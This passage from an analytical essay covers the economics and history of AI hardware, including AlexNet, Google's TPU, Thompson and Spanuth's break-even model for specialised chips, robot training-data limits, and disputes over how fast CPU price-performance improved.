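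Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network, later known as AlexNet. They write in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that it had 60 million weights and that they used "a very efficient GPU implementation" to speed up training. Most entrants switched to convolutional networks the next year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's roughly 5%, and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task.

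Thompson and Spanuth credit the hardware with much of this in an earlier version of their paper (2018). They write that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, could not compete with other image-recognition methods before it moved to specialised processors. But a GPU did not guarantee a good result. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team trained a conventional classifier on one, and its error was 31.0%. The Toronto team also had a very large set of labelled pictures and a new training technique, dropout, which helps keep a network from memorising its examples.

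GPUs mattered because they made experiments short enough to repeat. Thompson and Spanuth quote an estimate by Nvidia, which sells GPUs, that a 2017 GPU ran AlexNet more than 35 times as fast as a CPU. At that ratio, training that takes a week on a GPU would take about eight months on a CPU. A small team that has to try many versions of a network can wait a week for each result, but not eight months. A company with a large cluster could have managed without GPUs, so in this case the specialised chip mainly increased the number of people who could do the research.

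### Google's first Tensor Processing Unit

Google began discussing special chips for its data centres in 2006. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, recall that the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare capacity in existing servers. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognise speech would require Google to double its data centres. It therefore quickly started work on its own chip for inference (running trained networks), aiming for ten times the performance of GPUs at the same cost, and bought GPUs for training.

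The TPU saves energy by passing numbers through its grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units instead of rereading them from memory. The chip first loads one weight into every unit. Input numbers then enter from the left and move across the grid, one unit per clock cycle. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a running total and sends the total on. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times. At 700 million cycles per second, the 65,536 units can do 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. The control circuits take up only 2% of the chip's area.

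Google had the TPU working in its data centres 15 months after the project began. According to the slides *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, the team invented the architecture and compiler and designed, built, tested and deployed the chip in that period. They saved time by keeping the design simple. The TPU plugs into an existing server like a graphics card and receives its instructions from the server's CPU. It has few energy-saving features and no circuits for skipping multiplications by zero. It also uses slow memory, and the team calculated that the memory of a contemporary GPU would have roughly tripled its speed.

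Software had held back Lisp machines and the neural chip CNAPS, but it was much less of a problem for Google's TPU. Google's developers already wrote their networks in TensorFlow, a programming framework that also ran on CPUs and GPUs, and their programs were only 100 to 1,500 lines long. The TPU team had to write the compiler and drivers, but it did not need to persuade anyone to write new applications.

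Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both in use in Google's data centres in 2015. They tested two networks of each common type.

| Type of network | Share of TPU use | GPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptrons (plain layered networks) | 61% | 2.5 and 0.3 | 41.0 and 18.5 |
| Long short-term memory networks (for sequences such as speech) | 29% | 0.4 and 1.2 | 3.5 and 1.2 |
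| Convolutional networks (mostly for images) | 5% | 1.6 and 2.7 | 40.3 and 71.0 |
| Average, weighted by use | | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The GPU did badly partly because Google's users were waiting for answers. For one of the networks, 99% of replies had to arrive within 7 milliseconds. GPUs work best on large batches of requests, but the K80 could meet this limit only with small ones, so it ran at 37% of its top speed, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. The TPU still spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and on one of the sequence networks it was no faster than the GPU.

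Some of the TPU's lead came from the chips it was compared with. The CPU did its arithmetic with longer floating-point numbers. The team converted only one of the six networks to 8-bit arithmetic for the CPU, which then ran it about 3.5 times as fast. The same speedup on all six would have cut the TPU's advantage over the CPU in work per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. By the time the paper came out, Nvidia also had a newer GPU, the P40, with about half the TPU's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, although it used several times as much power.

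The project also tested something close to Clemmensen's proposal. The team started with reprogrammable chips but gave them up because those available at the time could not match GPUs. Microsoft put reprogrammable chips into its data centres in 2015. They ran convolutional networks 2.3 times as fast as a server with ordinary processors, and Microsoft thought the next generation might reach 7 times, or 17 with more careful layout. On such networks, the TPU was 40 and 71 times as fast as a somewhat faster server. To get the best from the reprogrammable chips, programmers also had to write long programs in a hardware-design language, whereas Clemmensen had expected programming them to be much like writing software.

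Google could have run voice search without the TPU by buying twice as many servers, so the chip determined the service's cost, not whether it was possible. At a large enough scale, though, a company decides what to offer based on cost. One of the six test networks came from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at the board game Go. In 1999, Hsu thought Go might be well beyond the reach of computers for some time.

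### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle in which CPU sales paid for better CPUs has begun to reverse. When progress was fastest, CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year, or about 50-fold in a decade. From 2008 to 2013 it improved by 8% a year, or about twofold in a decade. When CPUs improve more slowly, people replace their computers less often. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that PC owners were replacing their machines every five to six years instead of every four.

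Slower progress in CPUs also makes specialised chips more attractive. A specialised chip gives its buyer a single jump in speed, which stays valuable for longer if CPUs take longer to match it. Thompson and Spanuth work out how large the jump and the number of chips must be for a specialised chip to be worthwhile. Each buyer who switches takes away some of the money that would have helped pay to develop the next CPUs, so CPUs improve still more slowly and more buyers switch.

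The two authors compare processors with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, over a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach offered a universal home motor for $11.50, which could drive several appliances in turn. If such motors had improved as fast as computer chips, one standard model might have ended up in every appliance. But they improved slowly, and today a hand-held fan and a blender have quite different motors.

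In computing, Thompson and Spanuth expect a "fast lane" of users with powerful specialised chips and a "slow lane" of users who depend on CPUs. To benefit from a specialised chip, a task must consist of many calculations that can run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, need little data from memory each and tolerate low precision. Neural networks meet all these conditions. Databases mostly don't, although engineers have known for decades that a faster chip for them would be very useful. Other users will stay in the slow lane because they need too few chips to justify the cost of designing one, or because their calculations keep changing. Small users who together need enough chips may find it too hard to organise themselves, unless a cloud company builds the chip and rents it out. Robot makers could have the same difficulty if each sells only a few thousand machines.

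The slowdown in CPUs is well documented, but there is weaker evidence that customers leaving for specialised chips made it worse. Dennard scaling ended for physical reasons before many users had moved to those chips. People who keep a PC for six years instead of four buy fewer PCs, but they haven't necessarily switched to specialised processors.

Manufacturing also complicates the argument. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of a new leading-edge factory at about $7 billion in 2017. They found that such costs had risen by 11% a year while chip sales grew by 5%, and that the number of companies with a leading-edge factory had fallen from 25 to 4 in little more than a decade. But specialised chips need advanced factories too, and Thompson and Spanuth's model assumes that all processors can use the latest manufacturing technology. Sales of AI chips take money away from CPU design, but they may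 also help to pay for advanced factories and smaller transistors that CPU designers can use.

### In-house chips in 2026

Companies that benefit from specialised processors increasingly design their own chips. Thompson and Spanuth named Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba among the first to invest in them. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, Google had TPUs for both training and inference, and Amazon and Microsoft had their own AI chips. OpenAI had published speed tests of its first inference chip, Jalapeño, and was already developing a second. Anthropic confirmed that month that it was looking into designing chips itself. The companies want to cut costs, meet demand and depend less on Nvidia.

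OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers because its Jalapeño chip is not meant for training. Google divided the work the same way in 2013, designing a chip for inference and buying GPUs for training. A company that runs the same finished network billions of times knows which calculations its chip has to do, whereas researchers training new networks keep changing them.

OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, since it expects to need every chip itself. If other companies do the same, some of the fastest hardware will be available only to a few large firms.

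### Whether a GPU is a specialised processor

How well the history of AI supports either view depends largely on how one classifies the GPU. Thompson and Spanuth call it the most common type of specialised processor. By that definition, specialised hardware has already prevailed. They report, for example, that 2018 was the first year in which machines newly added to the list of the 500 biggest supercomputers got more of their performance from specialised processors than from universal ones. Moravec also counted graphics hardware as special hardware.

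But hardly any of Moravec's objections to specialised machines apply to GPUs. AI researchers bought GPUs as finished products instead of spending five years building them, and when their methods changed they wrote new programs. Thompson and Spanuth concede part of this. They write that GPUs "still benefited a broad range of applications" and expect later specialised chips to have narrower uses. They also make an exception for GPUs in their claim that few users adopted specialised processors in past decades. Apart from GPUs, their evidence from before the TPU comes mainly from areas such as military equipment and cryptocurrency mining, where buyers would pay a great deal for extra speed.

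Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether GPUs are classed as specialised or general-purpose. If they are specialised, Clemmensen was right to question Moravec's assumption, because a forecast based only on CPUs would miss the gains from GPUs. Nvidia's 35-fold gain on AlexNet equals about nine years of CPU progress at 48% a year, but 46 years at 8%. At the slower rate, a forecast based on CPU prices would be decades too late for any task that suits a GPU. If GPUs are general-purpose, Moravec's forecast needs only a small correction. The cheap mass-market computer he expected to run AI turned out to be a PC with a graphics card, so the relevant trend is the price of computing on GPUs.

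The disagreement arises because "specialised" can describe a chip's circuits or its market. A GPU's circuits are fast only at repetitive parallel work, and this specialisation explains its lead over the CPU. The GPU survived when the Connection Machine and CNAPS did not because its market is broad. A forecast of how fast AI programs will run on cheap hardware should therefore treat the GPU separately from the CPU. The GPU's success is much weaker evidence about whether AI developers need chips designed only for their own work, because they did not have to design the GPU.

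The TPU is better evidence on that point, since Google built it for neural networks alone and measured it against a GPU. The TPU was about 15 times as fast at inference in 2015, but that GPU had no special circuits for neural networks. Nvidia has since added matrix instructions to its GPUs, so a dedicated chip can gain little on the core arithmetic. Any large advantage for an in-house chip now has to come from something else, such as better data movement or avoiding Nvidia's prices.

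## The view that computing power is not the main limit

Moravec and Clemmensen argued about which kind of computer would first be fast and cheap enough for human-level AI. The answer matters only if computing speed is what holds AI back, which other readers of Moravec's paper doubted. If AI instead lacks knowledge, data or good mechanical hands, a faster chip of either kind will do little to speed the arrival of capable machines.

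### Knowledge and speed in the 1998 exchange

Moravec's evidence that AI improves with computer speed came from chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson objected that these examples were one-sided. Many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought computers were too slow for them. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and they blamed their slow progress on the huge amount that had to be encoded. If they were right, faster computers would not help them much.

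Moravec replied that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three founders of AI, had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations per second overnight, but he thought computing power was the main limit for the time being. That figure equals the 100 million MIPS of his forecast, so the other bottlenecks might start to matter around the forecast date.

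Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, was surprised that Moravec put so much weight on speed. He regarded speed as one necessary condition for intelligence and the right program structure as another. A suitable structure was fairly simple for chess, much harder to find for Go, and harder still for everyday thinking. Duch cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme started in 1982 to build computers for logical reasoning. Its backers advertised how many logical inferences per second the machines would make, but by Duch's account "not much came out of it". The project is ambiguous evidence, though. Its machines were specialised, so they could also have failed because ordinary computers caught up with them, as happened to Lisp machines.

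In reply, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that AI's computers were 100 million times less powerful than a human brain. That factor fits the one-MIPS machines that AI researchers typically used around 1990. By 1998 their machines ran at about 500 MIPS, which reduces the factor to 200,000, still far more than the difference between mouse and human. The comparison makes it plausible that no program could have reached human level on those computers. But it doesn't show that a big enough computer would be sufficient. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, and elephants don't have human intelligence.

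The later history of language programs supports both men. Large language models learned a great deal without anyone encoding it fact by fact, and training them took enormous computing power, as Moravec expected. The models also needed a huge amount of text, which people had already written for other purposes, while robots have no such supply of data to learn from.

### The 100,000-year data gap

A robot has to learn which movements to make as the scene in front of it changes, so its training data must combine video with a record of motor commands. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then contained about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect.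 At that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as was used to train ChatGPT.

Companies collect most of this data by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through the same task by remote control. In *Common misconceptions about the complexity in robotics vs AI*, Harimus (2024) describes a cheap robot with few sensors, built for work in convenience stores. A newcomer with a virtual-reality headset could do the robot's task within a couple of minutes, but automating it was very hard. Since the robot succeeded with a person in control, its mechanical parts were good enough for that job. Harimus concludes that data are the bottleneck, and that their variety and precision matter as well as their amount.

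Everyday tasks also require more separate skills than people notice. In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), a roboticist describes filming himself opening a bag of dates. He counted about 14 skills in 36 seconds, such as tightening his grip when the bag slipped. Teams at Google had needed two to three years to develop a general system for one skill, grasping. At that pace, developing the other 13 one at a time would take 26 to 39 years, and nobody knew how to combine them afterwards. He was also less satisfied with the hardware than Harimus was. The home robots he discussed could not crouch to pick lint off the floor or stand on a chair to change a light bulb, even with a person steering them.

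Goldberg considers two cheaper sources of data and finds both inadequate for teaching robots to handle objects. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk. But when a gripper touches an object, the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across the surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but flat images don't show exactly how fingers moved in three dimensions. He recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million parcels. Those data are accurate but cover few kinds of task.

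The 100,000-year forecast assumes a constant rate of data collection, but the rate has increased. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the company had 270,000 hours of recordings by November 2025, about 31 years' worth, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would collect 59 years of data per calendar year and close Goldberg's gap in about 1,700 years. If it doubled its rate every year, it would close the gap in the eleventh year. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models, either. Children learn to use their hands with a few years of practice. Goldberg nevertheless made the same case again in January 2026, in an interview titled *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

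### Touch and mechanical hands

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks many companies are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure planned to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers already had good ways to record them. For example, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

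Human hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The woman without feeling in her fingertips did eventually light the match, so that feeling was not strictly necessary. But she had learned to handle small objects while her sense of touch was intact, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. Harimus makes a similar point about teleoperation. People can steer a robot that has no sense of touch because they already know how objects behave, so their success doesn't tell us whether a program could learn the same skills from video alone.

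Brooks also sees a mechanical limit. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none is strong and durable enough for industrial work, where robots still use two-fingered grippers and suction cups. He expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

### Learning from human video

Several studies from 2026 tested how much robots can learn from videos of people. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of video, most of it filmed with head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workplaces. Software estimated how the hands moved in each video and converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The team used 256 Nvidia GB200 GPUs to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

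The researchers repeated this training with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They then gave each model a small number of demonstrations on a real robot, 100 for most tasks, and tested it on five tasks, including sorting cards, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partial success and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most, or by about 0.1 for each doubling of the data.

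The models' error in predicting hand movements in new videos fell just as steadily:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Here L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video, presumably in thousands of hours. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. With D in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the video lowers the error by the same 0.002, so each further reduction of that size takes twice as much additional video as the last.

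Other groups found the same pattern. *Motus2* (2026) reports it for 2,000 to 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras, and *$\lambda_0$* (2026) for humanoid robots that both walk and handle objects.

These results count against Goldberg's doubts about video, because rough estimates of hand movements were useful in large numbers. They also weaken Brooks's argument, since the robot in Zheng and colleagues' study worked from camera images and its joint positions, without a sense of touch. But that robot needed demonstrations of each task and still failed often, whereas Brooks was writing about hands that can do whatever a person's can.

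### What extra computing power adds

Using human video requires a lot of computing power, but computing power cannot replace the video. In an experiment reported in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), researchers varied the amount of human video from 0 to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data, the model and the number of training steps the same. The success rate on four tasks with a real robot rose with every increase in video, with no extra training.

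In Zheng and colleagues' study, models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video improved at first, but with longer training they stalled or got worse because they fitted their few examples too closely. A faster chip would only have brought them to that point sooner.

More computing power does help when a model has not yet learned all it can from its data. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models, which predict how a scene will change after each movement, so that a robot can try out plans in the model before it acts. Their models had between 22 million and 8 billion weights and all learned from the same 6,692 hours of robot activity, taken from 23 public datasets. The prediction error fell so regularly with computing power that a curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the error of the two largest. Skills in a simulated kitchen appeared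 in a fixed order:

| Skill | Arithmetic operations in training when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a given position | about 10²⁰ |
| Doing so while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching round an obstacle | 10²¹ to 10²² |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10²² |

Computing power limited the smaller models, but the largest were already close to the lowest error that the curve allows for these data and this training method. On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-weight model grasped objects in 67% of trials but picked them up and put them elsewhere in only 27%.

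Robot laboratories could also get far more computing power from existing chips. The biggest training run in Zholus and colleagues' study took 9.5 × 10²² operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶, over 5,000 times as many, to train its language model Grok 4 in 2025. In Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-2025, the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% of the computing power of the leading models in other fields. Epoch AI concludes that computing power does not seem to be holding them back. Small laboratories cannot spend as much as xAI, so cheaper chips would still help some researchers.

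*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against applying the scaling laws of language models to robots. Those laws treat every piece of data as equally informative, but recordings of robots are so similar that much of a dataset is effectively repetition. The laws also include only the computation used in training, not the hours that robots and their operators spend collecting data. A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot, either. In Zholus and colleagues' first attempt at the obstacle task, small models often beat larger ones, and performance rose with size only after the team trained the models to predict further ahead.

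### Cheaper data and better use of it

Generalist AI said in 2025 that data no longer limited robotics. Its next model, GEN-1, was first trained without robot data, on more than half a million hours of recordings that people made with cheap wearable devices while they worked. Generalist AI then trained the model on about an hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor, GEN-0, succeeded 64% of the time, and a model without the initial training succeeded 19% of the time.

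GEN-1 also had more computing power and better training methods than GEN-0, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gain came from data. Generalist AI has found a way to buy data cheaply, but its robots still improve when it buys more, so in that sense data still limit what they can do. The company found that models with 1 billion weights stopped benefiting from additional data, while models with 6 billion or more kept improving. More data therefore create a need for larger models and more computing power.

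Better models may need much less data for each new task. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced a model that can attempt a short task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. For some tasks the demonstration can come from a simulator, even though the model had never trained on simulated data. A simulator used only to show a trained model what to do doesn't have to reproduce every detail of friction.

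Precise work may remain expensive, however. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) examines three tasks, including putting a peg into a hole, with programs supplying the demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate followed the rule

log N = a + b / (P − c)

where N is the number of demonstrations, P is the error that the task allows, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each case. As P shrinks towards c, N grows extremely fast. If a and c were both zero, for instance, a task that takes 1,000 demonstrations with a tolerance of two millimetres would take a million with a tolerance of one. Computers can produce a million demonstrations in simulation, but for contact between real objects Goldberg's doubts about accuracy still apply.

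Computing power could also ease the data limit indirectly, by helping researchers find methods that learn from less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that human learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. If AI systems designed an equally efficient method inside a data centre, it would probably work for physical tasks too. Forethought expects data shortages to slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. This is a reason to expect the data limit to weaken, but it gives little indication of when, because no robot yet learns as efficiently as a person.

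### How much time a faster chip would save

Generalist AI's figures for GEN-0 suggest, roughly, that collecting data takes much longer than training on it. Its training system could take in 6.85 years of recordings per day, so one pass through all 270,000 hours took about four and a half days. Collecting that many hours at 10,000 a week takes 27 weeks. A chip ten times as fast, whether general-purpose or specialised, would save about four days on each pass, but collecting the data would still take half a year.

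Training can take much longer than one pass, though. Generalist AI trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months, adding new data along the way, because the model kept improving. Faster chips might have shortened the training or allowed a larger model in the same time. They would most help a company that already has more recordings than it can use. For robots that lack suitable data, faster chips mainly shorten the experiments between rounds of data collection. They help even less with robots that lack durable fingers or a sense of touch, because engineers have to build those parts and test them until they wear out.

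## How large a speed-up must be to justify a specialised chip

When computing speed limits a project, the buyer can either replace general-purpose chips every few years with better ones or pay more for a specialised chip that is faster from the first day. In the 2018 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth calculate how much faster the specialised chip must be to justify its higher price. The required speed-up depends mainly on how many chips the maker produces and how quickly general-purpose chips improve.

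### The break-even formula

Suppose that one specialised chip costs as much as a series of general-purpose chips bought one after another over T years. Thompson and Spanuth compare how much work the same money buys in that time. The specialised chip has a constant performance Pₛ, so it does Pₛ × T units of work. The general-purpose chips start at a lower performance, Pᵤ, but improve steadily, and together they do Pᵤ × (e^(rT) − 1)/r units. The specialised chip does at least as much work if

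Pₛ / Pᵤ ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

where r = ln(1 + λ) and λ is the yearly improvement of general-purpose chips. The left side is the speed-up on the day of purchase. The right side is the average performance of the general-purpose chips over the T years, as a multiple of their performance at the start. A specialised chip therefore has to beat the average of all the chips that its buyer could have used instead, including those that come out later.

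T depends on the prices. If buyers keep a general-purpose chip for m years and a specialised chip costs three times as much, T is 3m. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds cost the same amount, κ, to manufacture, and that sellers add the same percentage of profit. From Intel's accounts they estimate that fixed costs, such as design and factories, add about another κ to each general-purpose chip, which then costs 2κ. A specialised chip costs κ plus its share of a fixed cost F, divided among N chips. So:

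T = m × (κ + F/N) / 2κ = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

They set m at 4 years, κ at $50 and F at $30 million, the cost of a design that uses an older manufacturing process. A leading-edge design cost about $80 million at the time.

As an example, take a company that orders 167,000 specialised chips while general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, Thompson and Spanuth's rate for 2000 to 2004:

- Each chip's share of the fixed cost is $30 million / 167,000, or about $180.
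- The specialised chip costs $50 + $180 = $230, and the general-purpose chip costs $100.
- T is 4 × 2.3 = 9.2 years.
- r is ln(1.48) = 0.392, so rT is 3.6.
- The required speed-up is (e^3.6 − 1) / 3.6 = 35.6 / 3.6, or 9.9.

A specialised chip that is ten times as fast as a general-purpose one just pays for itself. Thompson and Spanuth consider a tenfold speed-up realistic, based on programs that ran on Google's TPU, and a hundredfold one very large. The table gives their results for three speed-ups and the value of T that each implies.

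| Speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year (2000–2004) | T | Chips needed at 8% a year (2008–2013) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |
| 10 | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
| 100 | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 82 years |

In the early 2000s, a specialised chip with a market of about 83,000 units was justified only if it was a hundred times as fast as a general-purpose one. Ten years later, a twofold speed-up was enough for a market of that size.

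The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the fixed cost. If general-purpose chips improve by 8% a year, a leading-edge design costing $80 million raises the number needed for a tenfold speed-up from 27,000 to 72,000. Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line, converting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, which makes little difference. Converting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million and raise the requirement to nearly 480,000 chips. Users who have paid for such a conversion are also slow to move back if general-purpose chips start improving quickly again.

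### A chip in use for 46 years

The values of T show a flaw in the model. In the 27,000-chip case, the specialised chip costs about $1,160 and the general-purpose one $100, so the comparison holds only if the buyer uses the specialised chip for 46 years. Epoch AI estimates that the typical life of Nvidia's AI chips is three to six years.

A more realistic version caps the use of the chip at L years, say five. The $1,160 would pay for a single general-purpose chip, regularly replaced, for 46 years. Spent within five years, it pays for T/L of them running side by side, or about 9.3. The specialised chip has to do as much as all of them together:

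Pₛ / Pᵤ ≥ (T/L) × (e^(rL) − 1) / (rL) = 9.3 × 1.22 = 11.3

This assumes that the buyer can spread the work over several general-purpose chips without losing time. Tasks that suit specialised hardware usually consist of many parallel calculations, so the assumption is often reasonable. If a task can't be divided, one fast chip is worth more than the formula implies.

In this case the correction is small, since the required speed-up rises only from 10 to about 11. In others it is large. With use capped at five years, the numbers of chips needed become:

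| Speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 194,000 |
| 10 | 85,000 | 31,000 |
| 100 | 7,600 | 2,900 |

A twofold speed-up at 8% now requires more than twice as many chips to justify a specialised chip, because the buyer loses 12 of the 17 years of use that the original calculation allowed. A hundredfold speed-up requires far fewer, because general-purpose chips no longer have decades to catch up. The slowdown in CPUs also matters less than Thompson and Spanuth calculated. For a tenfold speed-up, it reduces the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.8 instead of 6.

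Another simplification biases the formula against specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth assume that general-purpose chip performance rises smoothly, as if buyers always had the newest chip, but buyers pay for a new one only every four years. When performance improves by 48% a year, the smooth curve averages 2.4 times the performance of a chip bought at the start of the four years, compared with 1.2 times when it improves by 8% a year.

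Both corrections make specialised chips look better in the years of fast CPU progress. The chips mostly failed in those years, so they must have had some other disadvantage.

### What a delay costs

The model leaves out the delay that Moravec complained of, because it treats the specialised chip as ready on the day the buyer chooses it. If the design takes D years, the speed-up over the general-purpose chip on sale at the start has to be larger by a factor of

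e^(rD) = (1 + λ)^D

Over a delay of five years, the chips on sale become 7.1 times as fast if they improve by 48% a year, and 1.5 times as fast if they improve by 8%. In the version of the model with five years of use, a specialised chip that has to be ten times as fast on arrival must therefore be designed to be 71 times as fast as the chips on sale at the start if the yearly improvement is 48%, and 15 times as fast if it is 8%.

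The delay explains how Moravec's robotics colleagues could fail with special-purpose machines while later designers succeeded. If ordinary computers get 48% faster each year, a planned tenfold lead shrinks to 1.4 times over the five-year delay Moravec described as typical, and they catch up within another year. If they get only 8% faster each year, the lead is still 6.8 times after five years, and they need about another 25 years to catch up. Moravec's colleagues also built only a handful of machines for a few laboratories, so the design cost per machine was high.

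The correction applies only to speed-ups that designers forecast. Google measured the 29-fold lead of its first TPU when the chip was already in use, so that figure already accounts for the 15 months the project took. Over that time, a forecast lead would have shrunk by a factor of 1.1 at 8% a year and 1.6 at 48%.

### How fast CPUs improved

The results depend heavily on λ, and economists disagree about its value. Thompson and Spanuth took 48% and 8% from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for processors. They use the figures as yearly gains in performance per dollar, but their chart labels them as yearly falls in price. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel also give the 8% as a fall in price in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015).

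The difference is small at 8% but large at 48%. If the price of a given performance falls by 48%, a dollar buys 1/0.52 = 1.92 times as much, a gain of 92%. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up needs about 340,000 chips in the original model instead of 167,000, and a five-year delay loses a factor of 26 in performance per dollar. A gain of 92% is close to the yearly doubling that Moravec reported for the late 1990s. In that case, his pessimism about special machines was even better founded than Thompson and Spanuth's figures suggest.

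Byrne and his co-authors think the figure for later years is badly wrong. The official index follows the price of each chip model from one period to the next. This works as long as the seller cuts the price of old models when better ones appear, as Intel did at first. The published version of the paper, *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017), reports that Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced after 2009. If old models keep their list price, the index shows no change, even when a new model offers much more for the same money.

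Byrne and colleagues therefore estimated the price of a given level of performance on standard test programs. They found that it fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by 6%. Their estimate implies that performance per dollar rose by 72% a year. If they are right, CPUs never became a weak competitor, and the main reason Thompson and Spanuth give for the rise of specialised chips no longer holds.

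Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, argues that the slowdown is real. He built another index from detailed features of Intel's chips, using shop prices as well as list prices, and found that prices had fallen much more slowly over the previous decade. He thinks the 42% is most likely a statistical artefact, because test scores alone leave out features that affect what a chip costs to make, and changes in those features can then appear in the estimate as changes in price. He also found slower price falls in memory chips and in chips that contract factories make to order, which Intel's pricing policy does not affect. Intel introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years until 2014, but the next one took nearly five.

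Flamm's evidence covers more kinds of chips, and the slowdown is hard to doubt, but 8% is probably too low. Byrne and colleagues report that the test scores of new desktop chips rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, down from 60% in the 1990s, and that the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together these figures imply, without any statistical model of prices, that performance per dollar rose by about 45% a year. However, the test scores count additional processor cores in full, and many programs use only one or two. On another set of tests, which Thompson and Spanuth cite from Hennessy and Patterson, performance rose by 22% a year after 2005, compared with 52% before.

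A rate of 22% is a reasonable middle value, although it measures performance and not performance per dollar. With use capped at five years, a tenfold speed-up then needs about 44,000 chips. The cost of a delay varies much more between the estimates:

| Yearly improvement of the general-purpose chip | Factor lost in 15 months | In 3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (official index, 2008–2013) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
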